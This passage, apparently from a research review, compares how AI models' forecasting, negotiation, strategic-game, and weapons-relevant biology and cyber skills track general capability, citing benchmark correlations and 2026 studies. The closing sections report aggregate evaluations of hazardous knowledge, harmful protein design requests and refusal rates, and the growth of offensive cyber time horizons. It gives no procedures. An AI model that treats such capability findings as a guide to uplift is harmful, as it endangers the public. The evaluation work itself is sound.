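| Starsim | Infections without a vaccine | 0.75 | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim | Infections with a vaccine | 0.67 | 23 of 23 |
| FreeCiv | Quantities | 0.59 | None |
| FreeCiv | Events, after learning a new fact | 0.38 | None |
| FreeCiv | Rare events | 0.34 | 9 of 24 |
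| FreeCiv | Mid-range events | 0.18 | None |

A combined score from all nine tasks has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ECI (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). This is higher than for any single task, partly because combining scores cancels some of the noise.

The FreeCiv mid-range questions look like an exception only because the models were bad at them. The models' forecasts had a correlation of just 0.19 with the true probabilities, while the base rate (how often similar events happened in other games) had a correlation of 0.47. More capable models were still better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (a correlation of 0.72 with the ECI), but this hardly improved their scores, which also depend on how high or low a model tends to guess. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on FreeCiv's rare events and 22nd on its mid-range events, and across all models the two rankings have a correlation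 of −0.70. A model that gives low probabilities to everything will do well on rare events and badly on mid-range ones.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built an earlier version of the benchmark on FreeCiv alone, and its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the ECI across 30 models. How closely forecasting seems to follow general capability therefore depends heavily on the questions.

### The search for a separate forecasting skill

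Lee and colleagues also compared their combined score with three leaderboards for real-world forecasts. *FutureEval*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, runs models with a fixed prompt on the site's questions. Prophet Arena uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, mixes prediction-market questions with questions that a program generates from databases of economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts.

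| Leaderboard | Models | Correlation with ECI | Correlation with simulation score | Same, with ECI held fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.49 |

The partial correlation between a and b, with c held fixed, is

(r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

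For the 17 models on ForecastBench, the simulation score correlates with the ECI at 0.79. If general capability were the only link between the two forecasting scores, they would correlate at 0.49, the product of their correlations with the ECI (0.79 × 0.62). The actual correlation is 0.37, so their partial correlation, controlling for the ECI, is negative.

All three intervals include zero, and they are so wide that the data are about as consistent with a strong forecasting skill as with none. Even a clearly positive result would be ambiguous, because the ECI measures general capability imperfectly. Suppose the ECI, the simulation score and a leaderboard all measure the same single ability, each with a little error, so that every pair correlates at 0.9. The formula then gives 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47, which is not far below the FutureEval figure, even though this example has no separate forecasting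 skill.

ForecastBench's correlation with the ECI is 0.62, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.88, which is close to the median for benchmarks in different categories. The figure is less certain because six of the eight most capable models in the study had no ForecastBench score. Models can also see the current market price when they answer market questions, so their scores on those questions may partly measure how closely they stick to the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price and none had reliably beaten it.

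The three simulated worlds allow a similar test. Models' scores in different worlds correlate at 0.68 to 0.82, but these correlations fall to 0.14 to 0.43 when the ECI is held fixed, and the intervals around the lower values also include zero. There is little sign that models that forecast cities better than their ECI predicts also do so for epidemics.

Knowledge of the particular world may matter more. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Models that knew more made better mid-range forecasts, even with the ECI held fixed (a partial correlation of 0.59), although the link nearly disappeared for rare events. Claude Fable drafted the statements and scored highest on them. The study also didn't vary knowledge experimentally, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a developer could improve a model's forecasts about a subject by teaching it that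 subject.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how far a model's forecasting skill can depart from its general capability. The 24 combined scores typically depart from a fitted straight line by the equivalent of about 5.5 ECI points, or nearly five months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's o3, with an ECI of 147, forecast about as well as the line predicts for a model at 157. Some of this variation is noise. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, which did not equalise the computation they used, so o3 may have used more computation per answer. Nobody has shown that OpenAI gave o3 this advantage on purpose.

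### Where more capable models forecast worse

More capable models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that they did worse than less capable ones at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing.

The clearest evidence that more capable models can forecast worse comes from simulated epidemics. Models saw 60 steps of exponential growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, by which time a public-health intervention had reversed the growth. Accuracy correlated with the ECI at −0.62. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

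Real data gave similar results: −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices before the 2008 crash and −0.59 for hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these three cases knowing that the trend had broken. For measles, they used 1,339 seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for a break in trend. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

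The models answered with five percentiles, and the error was mainly in the highest. More capable models recognised the exponential growth and extended it, which raised their 90th percentile but not their 10th. The scoring rule for quantities penalises a percentile more the further it is from the outcome. If 100 cases occur, the penalty is 0.1 × 900 = 90 points for a 90th percentile of 1,000, and 990 points for one of 10,000. A yes-or-no question can hide this difference, since forecasters who gave these two percentiles might give the same probability that cases will exceed 50. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts for FreeCiv into yes-or-no answers and used the Brier score, the more capable models scored better.

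Knowing the subject did not reliably help. When the prompt named COVID-19, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country and its inflation made no difference, even though models could identify nearly all the crises when asked directly. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still extrapolated the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Within the Llama 3.1 family, both larger size and post-training made such errors worse.

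In the November study's epidemics, however, the more capable models did better, perhaps because the reports gave the disease's parameters. The study also found a positive correlation for quantities in FreeCiv, where the earlier study had found −0.42 at its longest horizon. When Lee and colleagues returned to the measles data, they found that the real number of cases at twenty weeks exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should do so at most 25% of the time, so most of those forecasts were too low. The two findings are compatible if a minority of forecasts were far too high, because a few enormous errors can dominate an average. A model that scores well on yes-or-no questions may still make errors of this kind about epidemics and financial crises, where governments would particularly want its warnings.

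### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which are automated systems built around one or more models. Its logarithmic head-to-head score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better. For example, if the bot team gives 60% to something that happens and the professionals give it 73%, the bot team scores about −20 on that yes-or-no question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the whole series of comparisons.

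| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals had a clear lead over the bots in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

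In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the tournament before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while bots held five of the top ten places, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

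The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best systems on that benchmark are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The Metaculus comparison is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

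### Forecasting and the pace of general progress

Forecasting appears to have caught up much faster than general capability would predict. The best ECI score rose by about 10 points between September 2024 and April 2025, from OpenAI's o1-mini to o3, while the bots made no visible progress against the professionals. At the usual pace, the best score would have risen by about another 10 points over the next nine months or so, and in that time the bots almost closed the gap with the professionals.

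Some of the contrast is noise. The 95% interval for the second quarter of 2025 is −28.6 to −11.4, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score might have been about −15 in all four early seasons. An improvement from −15 to −1 would still be large.

Much of the improvement may have come from the software around the models, such as news searches and the averaging of several forecasts. Metaculus enters bots that use nearly the same simple prompt every season. One of them came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, because the best entrants had pulled ahead of what a current model achieves with a simple prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites Metaculus results showing that in May 2026 AI was approaching the website's combined public forecast but was still far behind professional forecasters.

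In 2025, Lu extrapolated the Brier scores of successive models and expected them to match expert forecasters before May 2027. The bot team matched the experts about a year before that date, but Lu's extrapolation covered single models with a fixed prompt, and those may still be on schedule. The evidence for an unusually fast rise in forecasting skill is therefore much stronger for complete forecasting systems than for the models inside them.

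Forecasting may also have caught up early because it requires less general capability than it seemed to when researchers regarded it as mainly a matter of judgement. de Neufville now thinks that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One bot read election results in official Amharic documents to answer a question about Ethiopia. This advantage is greatest where relevant records exist, and the Metaculus questions mostly concern events a few months away. Nobody has yet run a comparable contest on questions that take ten years to resolve.

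## Bargaining and strategic games

Forecasting can warn people about a danger, but they often need an agreement to act on it. The evidence on AI bargaining is thinner than on forecasting. Most studies cover ten models or fewer, and most measure how well a model does for its own side, which isn't the same as finding good agreements.

### Winning, claiming and creating value

Tests of bargaining and strategy mix three skills: winning zero-sum games, claiming a larger share of a deal, and creating value by finding a deal that leaves both sides better off. In a zero-sum game such as poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so winning is the only skill to measure.

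Suppose a seller would accept $20,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $24,000. Immediate delivery is worth an extra $900 to the buyer and costs the seller $300.

| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000, delivery next month | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $21,400, delivery next month | $2,600 | $1,400 | $4,000 |
| $22,300, immediate delivery | $2,600 | $2,000 | $4,600 |

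A test that scores only the buyer's gain would rate a deal that hurts the seller the same as one that doesn't. A buyer who haggles the price down from $22,000 to $21,400 gains $600 at the seller's expense. A buyer who instead pays $22,300 for immediate delivery, which is worth $900 to them, also gains $600, but the seller loses nothing.

Of the skills used in bargaining and strategic games, only creating value is plainly a coordination skill. MacAskill had it in mind when he wrote that rivals could safely share a system that finds agreements they both prefer. Skill at claiming value gives one side an advantage, which cancels out if both sides have equally good AI negotiators. Skill at zero-sum games is even further from coordination, since it may be as useful to a military planner as to a diplomat.

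### Fifty generated games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested twelve models on card games whose rules a program had generated, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. All are zero-sum betting games for two players with hidden cards. In one, the players bet, may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of paying a chip, then bet again. If either player holds a pair, both then choose at the same time whether to press, hold or bluff.

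The program produced 12,351 candidate games. Automatic checks removed those that were too long, favoured one seat or contained rules that rarely applied, which left 2,000. The team then picked 50 of these that differed from one another as much as possible.

Nine models played one another in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice and swapped seats in between, which reduces the effect of luck. The team then gave each model a strength, in chips per game, so that the strengths best fit the results:

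expected margin = strength of model A − strength of model B,

where the margin is the chips A gains minus the chips B gains. GPT-6 Astra had the highest strength, at +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B had by far the lowest, at −2.56. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within 0.1 of GPT-6 Astra, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight most complex. Part of that increase comes from larger stakes, but after adjusting for them the gap was still 1.35 times as large on the complex games. The smaller games no longer separate the leading models. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 games and had ten models play against it. The five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

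The team also tested whether the ranking carries over to new games.

| New test | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten new betting games, with predictions fixed before play | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three further card games | 0.66, 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Board game with hidden pieces of the map | 0.79 |
| Market with repeated competition between products | 0.78 |
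| Negotiation over a four-issue contract | 0.82 |
| Last six games combined | 0.95 |

A model's strength at generated card games therefore predicts its results in quite different contests. But in the market and the negotiation, the score is the difference between the two players' earnings, so any value that both sides gain equally cancels out. The 0.82 figure shows that models that are good at the card games also earn more than the other side in a negotiation, but it isn't evidence that they find deals that are better for both sides.

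### A separate strategic factor?

Shadarevian and colleagues next checked whether general capability explains these results, measuring it with LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. LMArena scores correlate at 0.75 with the 50-game ranking and 0.72 with the combined results on the six new games. If the two sets of games were related only through what LMArena measures, they would correlate at about 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54, but they correlate at 0.95.

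The partial correlation, controlling for LMArena scores, is 0.90. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because only ten models played the new games. The team had planned the test in advance for three of the six games, not including the negotiation, and it gave 0.98 on those three.

Models that do well in these games therefore share something that LMArena does not capture. This could be a strategic skill partly separate from general capability, or it could be general capability itself. As with the forecasting scores, an imperfect measure of capability can leave a high partial correlation without any separate skill. For example, if one ability determines all the scores, and each set of games correlates with it at 0.975 but LMArena at only 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.89, almost the same as the published figure.

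The rankings of two leading models suggest that LMArena's errors play a part. Among eleven models, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on LMArena but sixth in the 50 games, while GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on LMArena but first in the games. Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, also had GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Repeating the calculation with the ECI in place of LMArena would better test whether a strategic factor exists.

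Thinking time is another possible explanation. In all four model families tested, the version that thought longer won 0.06 to 0.53 more chips per game, although the gain was statistically clear in only one family. A model that ran at a higher effort setting in the games than on LMArena would seem to have a special strength in strategy.

Models also differ in which games they are good at. After correcting for noise, these game-specific differences account for about a third as much variance as the overall differences in strength (ratio 0.34, interval 0.20 to 0.54). Without Llama, whose very low score inflates the overall differences, the ratio rises to 0.65, but the interval widens to 0.14 to 1.31.

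Some of this variation comes from how strongly each game separates good players from bad ones. Parallel analysis kept only one common pattern, in which stronger models gain most in games where the best move depends on what happens later. Claude Fable 5.1 does look like a specialist, since it ranked first of ten in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three further card games.

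### Haggling over price

Studies of price negotiations have found a close link between models' bargaining skill and their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. The researchers combined the discounts each model won as a buyer, its resistance to discounts as a seller and its total profit into one negotiation score.

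| Measure | Correlation with negotiation score |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.93 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.87 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.80 |
| Number of parameters | 0.53 |

These correlations cover nine models at most, and a related analysis in the same study uses six. With nine models, the 95% interval around 0.93 would run from about 0.7 to 0.99, and with six its lower end would be about 0.5. The models also range from GPT-3.5 to o3, so they differ in release date as well as ability. A second experiment avoids that problem by using six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better prices as buyers and as sellers.

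The link between benchmark scores and bargaining success was looser in another study. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 negotiations between six models over an item that cost the seller 40 units and was worth up to 60 to the buyer. The seller won if the price was above 50. Models with higher benchmark scores generally won more often, but Gemini 1.5 Pro won 60% of its games as seller and GPT-4 Turbo won 8%, despite similar MMLU scores (85.9 and 85.4).

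Personality instructions affected results about as much as the choice of model. Sellers told to be competitive won 65% of the time and those told to be cunning won 64%, while cooperative sellers won 16% and sellers with no assigned personality won 33%. A model's results in such a game may therefore depend on how pushy its developer made it, as well as on how well it reasons. Cooperative models also had no way to score well, because price was the only thing to negotiate.

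### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of a stronger model more directly. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents traded on their behalf without further human input. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

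For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each.

The models were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that a better model gets better deals. But it covers only two models from one company, and Anthropic warns that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, which would exaggerate its effect on prices.

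The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as people with stronger agents rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Unlike in the study by Jeon and colleagues, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers did receive about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. The results may differ because participants in a market can turn to someone else if an agent pushes too hard.

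### Where the rankings disagree

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that bargaining performance among six models varied by role and did not consistently follow general capability. Each model played 120 games as a buyer and 120 as a seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two have similar benchmark scores.

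The opening offer also strongly influenced the final price. Across 100 games in which each model played against itself, the correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues see this as anchoring, a human bias in which the first number a person hears affects later judgements too much. Some correlation is reasonable, because a seller with higher costs should both ask for and receive more. But the models often opened at 50 regardless of their costs, which is harder to justify.

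A negotiation between six parties showed larger reversals. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated and extended a benchmark in which the parties must agree on five issues, such as the height of a new building. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum it will accept. A deal succeeds if it satisfies at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

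| Model | Base game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The table shows how often each model reached a successful deal. Mistral Small did better than GPT-4o mini in the base game and Game 2 but failed every time in Game 3. With 20 runs per game, a rate of 55% has a standard error of 11 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, although a fall from 80% to 0% could not be.

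GPT-4o mini's success rate in the base game also varied with the prompt, from 5% to 65% depending on which reasoning steps it specified. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not support an objective comparison of models.

The disagreement with GENSTRAT is smaller than it seems, because GENSTRAT's individual games also ranked models somewhat differently, and its results closely matched those from new games only after the team combined several games. A single negotiation is a poor measure of a model's bargaining ability. However, averaging over many contests hides weaknesses like the one Mistral Small showed in Game 3, and those weaknesses would matter to a government using AI in a particular treaty negotiation.

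Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Rationalis?* that bargaining does not improve with better models. They compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. People typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and usually did not adjust to changes in which side had the stronger position.

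Four small models are too few to establish a trend. Each model also negotiated against itself, so at a price of $225,000 it was both a weak seller and a successful buyer. The study's better evidence is that the models failed to adapt when one side gained an advantage, such as a good alternative offer.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Creating value in a negotiation requires knowing what each side cares about and making trades that reflect those priorities. Current models appear better at understanding priorities than at making such trades. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Buyer and seller each had private weights for the terms. In some trials, one or both also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

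The researchers scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted. They correctly identified the buyer's priorities in their written reasoning, but used this knowledge to please the buyer without asking for anything in return. For example, a seller who gave up a preferred interior or car model got almost the same price as one who did not. The final price depended much more on the first offer than on how much either side cared about price.

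The sum rose slightly with information, but a second experiment casts doubt on whether the information created value. When both sides had it, the sum for completed deals rose from 1.100 to 1.165, but the share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 5% to 13%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the average fell from 1.045 to 1.014. Cosentino and colleagues also required the models to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer. Among informed models, this requirement increased failures from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

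In GENSTRAT's card games, models made much better use of information about an opponent. In matches against simple programs, models that could read the program's full strategy won 0.72 more chips per game than those that could not. In five games for which Shadarevian and colleagues had calculated the best reply, the stronger models came close to it. Calculating a reply to a fixed strategy is a well-defined problem, whereas a negotiator has to make concessions over several turns to someone who also reacts to them. Current models seem to fail at this kind of negotiation. Cosentino and colleagues tested one main model and repeated the experiments with a second, so they cannot show whether the weakness shrinks as capability grows.

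### Whether joint gains rise with capability

The best direct comparison comes from GENSTRAT, where ten models negotiated a four-issue contract. The rank correlation with the 50-game ranking was 0.82 for a model's own earnings but only 0.54 for the joint value of its deals. Stronger models clearly took more for themselves, but their deals were only somewhat better overall.

The difference between 0.82 for own earnings and 0.54 for joint value could be due to chance. Each model took part in only about 14 negotiations, and a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.4 to 0.96 for own earnings and −0.1 to 0.9 for joint value. Joint value also depends on both negotiators, which makes one model's contribution harder to detect.

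Even a price negotiation can create value by producing a sale, because both sides lose without one when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. In the consumer-market study by Zhu and colleagues, o3 was the strongest negotiator on price but completed fewer deals than average at every budget level, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest but completed more than average. Some of GPT-3.5's extra deals were bad, with prices above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost, but o3 also failed to close sales that would have benefited both sides.

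Project Deal's results are similarly ambiguous. People with Opus agents completed more deals, but other people's agents might otherwise have made some of those deals. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The market in which people really exchanged their goods used only Opus agents and produced 186, while the other three averaged about 199. There is no sign in these totals that stronger agents increased trade overall.

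In the six-party negotiation, GPT-4o reached a deal acceptable to all six parties in 10% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in none, and DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B in 65%. Since the two Llama models have the same size and architecture, training a model to reason at length probably helps it find agreements that suit everyone. But Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the deal, one issue at a time, until it meets that party's minimum. The program reached unanimous deals in 47% of runs, more than most of the language models, so this kind of agreement may not require much general capability.

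Style can also affect joint gains. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a large competition between AI negotiators. According to Shah and colleagues, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value in negotiations where both sides could gain. Jeon and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their price-only game, where cooperative personas lost. Training a model to win price negotiations could therefore make it worse at reaching agreements.

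Joint gains probably rise with capability, but less reliably than individual winnings. If so, future models will by default become better advocates for their own side sooner than they become good mediators. Joint gains may then depend more on how developers train and instruct a model, giving developers more room to target this skill than the close link between price haggling and MMLU suggests.

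## Weapons-relevant biology and cyber skills

Whether a coordination skill arrives in time also depends on how fast dangerous skills develop relative to general capability. Knowledge related to weapons has followed general capability closely. Cyber skill roughly kept pace with it until early 2026 and may have pulled ahead since.

### Hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, measured how closely AI models' hazardous knowledge follows their general capability. It measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. To measure general capability, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used each model's score on the first component, which explained 70.8% of the variance.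 They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on WMDP. For 21 of the models, they also correlated WMDP ranks with ranks by estimated training computation.

| Part of WMDP | Rank correlation with general capability | Rank correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cyber | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper gives these figures as negative numbers because it counts a high WMDP score as less safe.

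Hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability about as strongly as harmless skills did. In the same study, the science test GPQA correlated with general capability at 0.78, and the reading test QuALITY at 0.89. But the models ranged in size from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and the researchers did not remove the effect of size. The correlations with computation suggest that this effect was large. Two of the 12 ordinary benchmarks, MMLU and MedQA, also include multiple-choice questions on biology or medicine, which probably raised the correlation between general capability and WMDP.

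Nobody appears to have repeated this calculation with the models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested how up to 22 models judge or carry out harmful actions, rather than what they know. Its results still show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between MMLU and one safety measure, how often a model correctly recognises harmless behaviour, was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20.

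A new calculation with WMDP might not reveal much, because scores on it have nearly stopped rising. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a chemistry score of 76.5% (± 4.2 points) for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from April 2025. The best chemistry score in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is 78.2%, for GLM-5.3, which is more than a year newer. The two teams may have asked the questions differently, but a test on which a year of progress adds about two points can hardly distinguish between leading models.

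The same scores suggest that hazardous knowledge depends partly on what a model trains on. Two of the four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Qwen3-Coder and CWM, specialise in programming. They scored 65.9% and 64.6% on chemistry, while the two general-purpose models scored 76.5% and 73.3%. This is weak evidence, because there are only four models and they also differ in size, but it fits the idea that developers can raise programming skill without raising chemistry knowledge equally.

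### Biology compared with experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with human specialists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading models.

| Skill | Experts' score | When a model first did better |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Written advice on failed biology experiments | 44% | Mid-2024 |
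| Advice on laboratory problems shown in images | 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Mid-2025 |

In 2022, the best models scored about 40% below the experts on the open-ended questions. By late 2025 they scored about 60% above them, with roughly 61% of the marks. On written troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts.

AISI doesn't compare these results with a general index, so they can't show directly whether biology was ahead of other skills. They do fit the threshold model, because models passed experts on one skill more than a year before another within the same field.

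The gap is similar in virology. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions on laboratory troubleshooting. The leading model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The low expert scores show that the questions are hard. A model with broad knowledge can score twice as high as a specialist and still be much less useful in a laboratory.

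If matching experts is the threshold for both skills, weapons-relevant biology came before forecasting. Models passed biologists on AISI's questions more than two years before the bot team on Metaculus matched professional forecasters in summer 2026. However, the forecasting standard was stricter, because the bots faced the combined forecasts of ten professionals, while the biology baseline comes from individual specialists. Outscoring a biologist on a written test is also a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous.

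### Biological design ability and refusal

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (August 2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues measured a more specialised skill, designing harmful proteins. They asked 32 models for 631 potentially harmful designs and used computer programs to estimate which answers were both biologically plausible and hazardous. Nobody made the proteins, so the results are predictions, not proof of danger. A model's risk score, the share of requests for which its answer passed every check, ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

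A model's refusal rate did not predict its risk score (rank correlation of −0.05), because models scored low either by refusing requests or by being bad at the task. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests and scored 1.1% or less, while nine others refused very few but still scored below 5%.

The ability to generate biological sequences had a partial rank correlation of 0.82 with the risk score, controlling for refusal rate. This ability is specific to one domain and can diverge from the general factor. DeepSeek-V3.2 is about a year newer than DeepSeek-V3 and more capable overall, but it had a lower risk score (18.4% against 24.4%), although both models answered nearly every request.

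Part of the 0.82 correlation also comes from the method. Quan and colleagues seem to measure ability by how often a model's answer contains a sequence of acceptable length, which is also one of the checks behind the risk score. Ten of the 32 models passed that check on fewer than 5% of requests, so their risk scores could not exceed 5%. Among the 16 models that passed it on at least 30% of requests, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.16 between ability and risk. The measure therefore separates models that can attempt such designs from models that can't, but it doesn't predict which of the more able models are riskier.

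### The pace of cyber progress

AISI measures time horizons for cyber skills in the same way as METR. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling about every eight months, which its trends report gives as an upper bound. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of 4.7 months from February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

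The drop from eight months to 4.7 is partly because the second estimate covers a different period, starting in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The safety research firm Lyptus Research made a separate estimate with ten security professionals. Lyptus also found that progress had sped up, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares the cyber estimates with METR's software results for the same periods.

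| Estimate | Success rate required | Period | Doubling time, cyber | Doubling time, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 6.4 months |

General capability grew at a similar pace, gaining 14 ECI points a year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that equals one doubling every 4.3 months. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber skill is too close to 4.2 or 4.3 for the difference to matter, since leaving out a single model moves the estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Until early 2026, then, cyber skill kept up with the general trend or grew somewhat more slowly.

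No reliable figure exists for the pace since then because the test is too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

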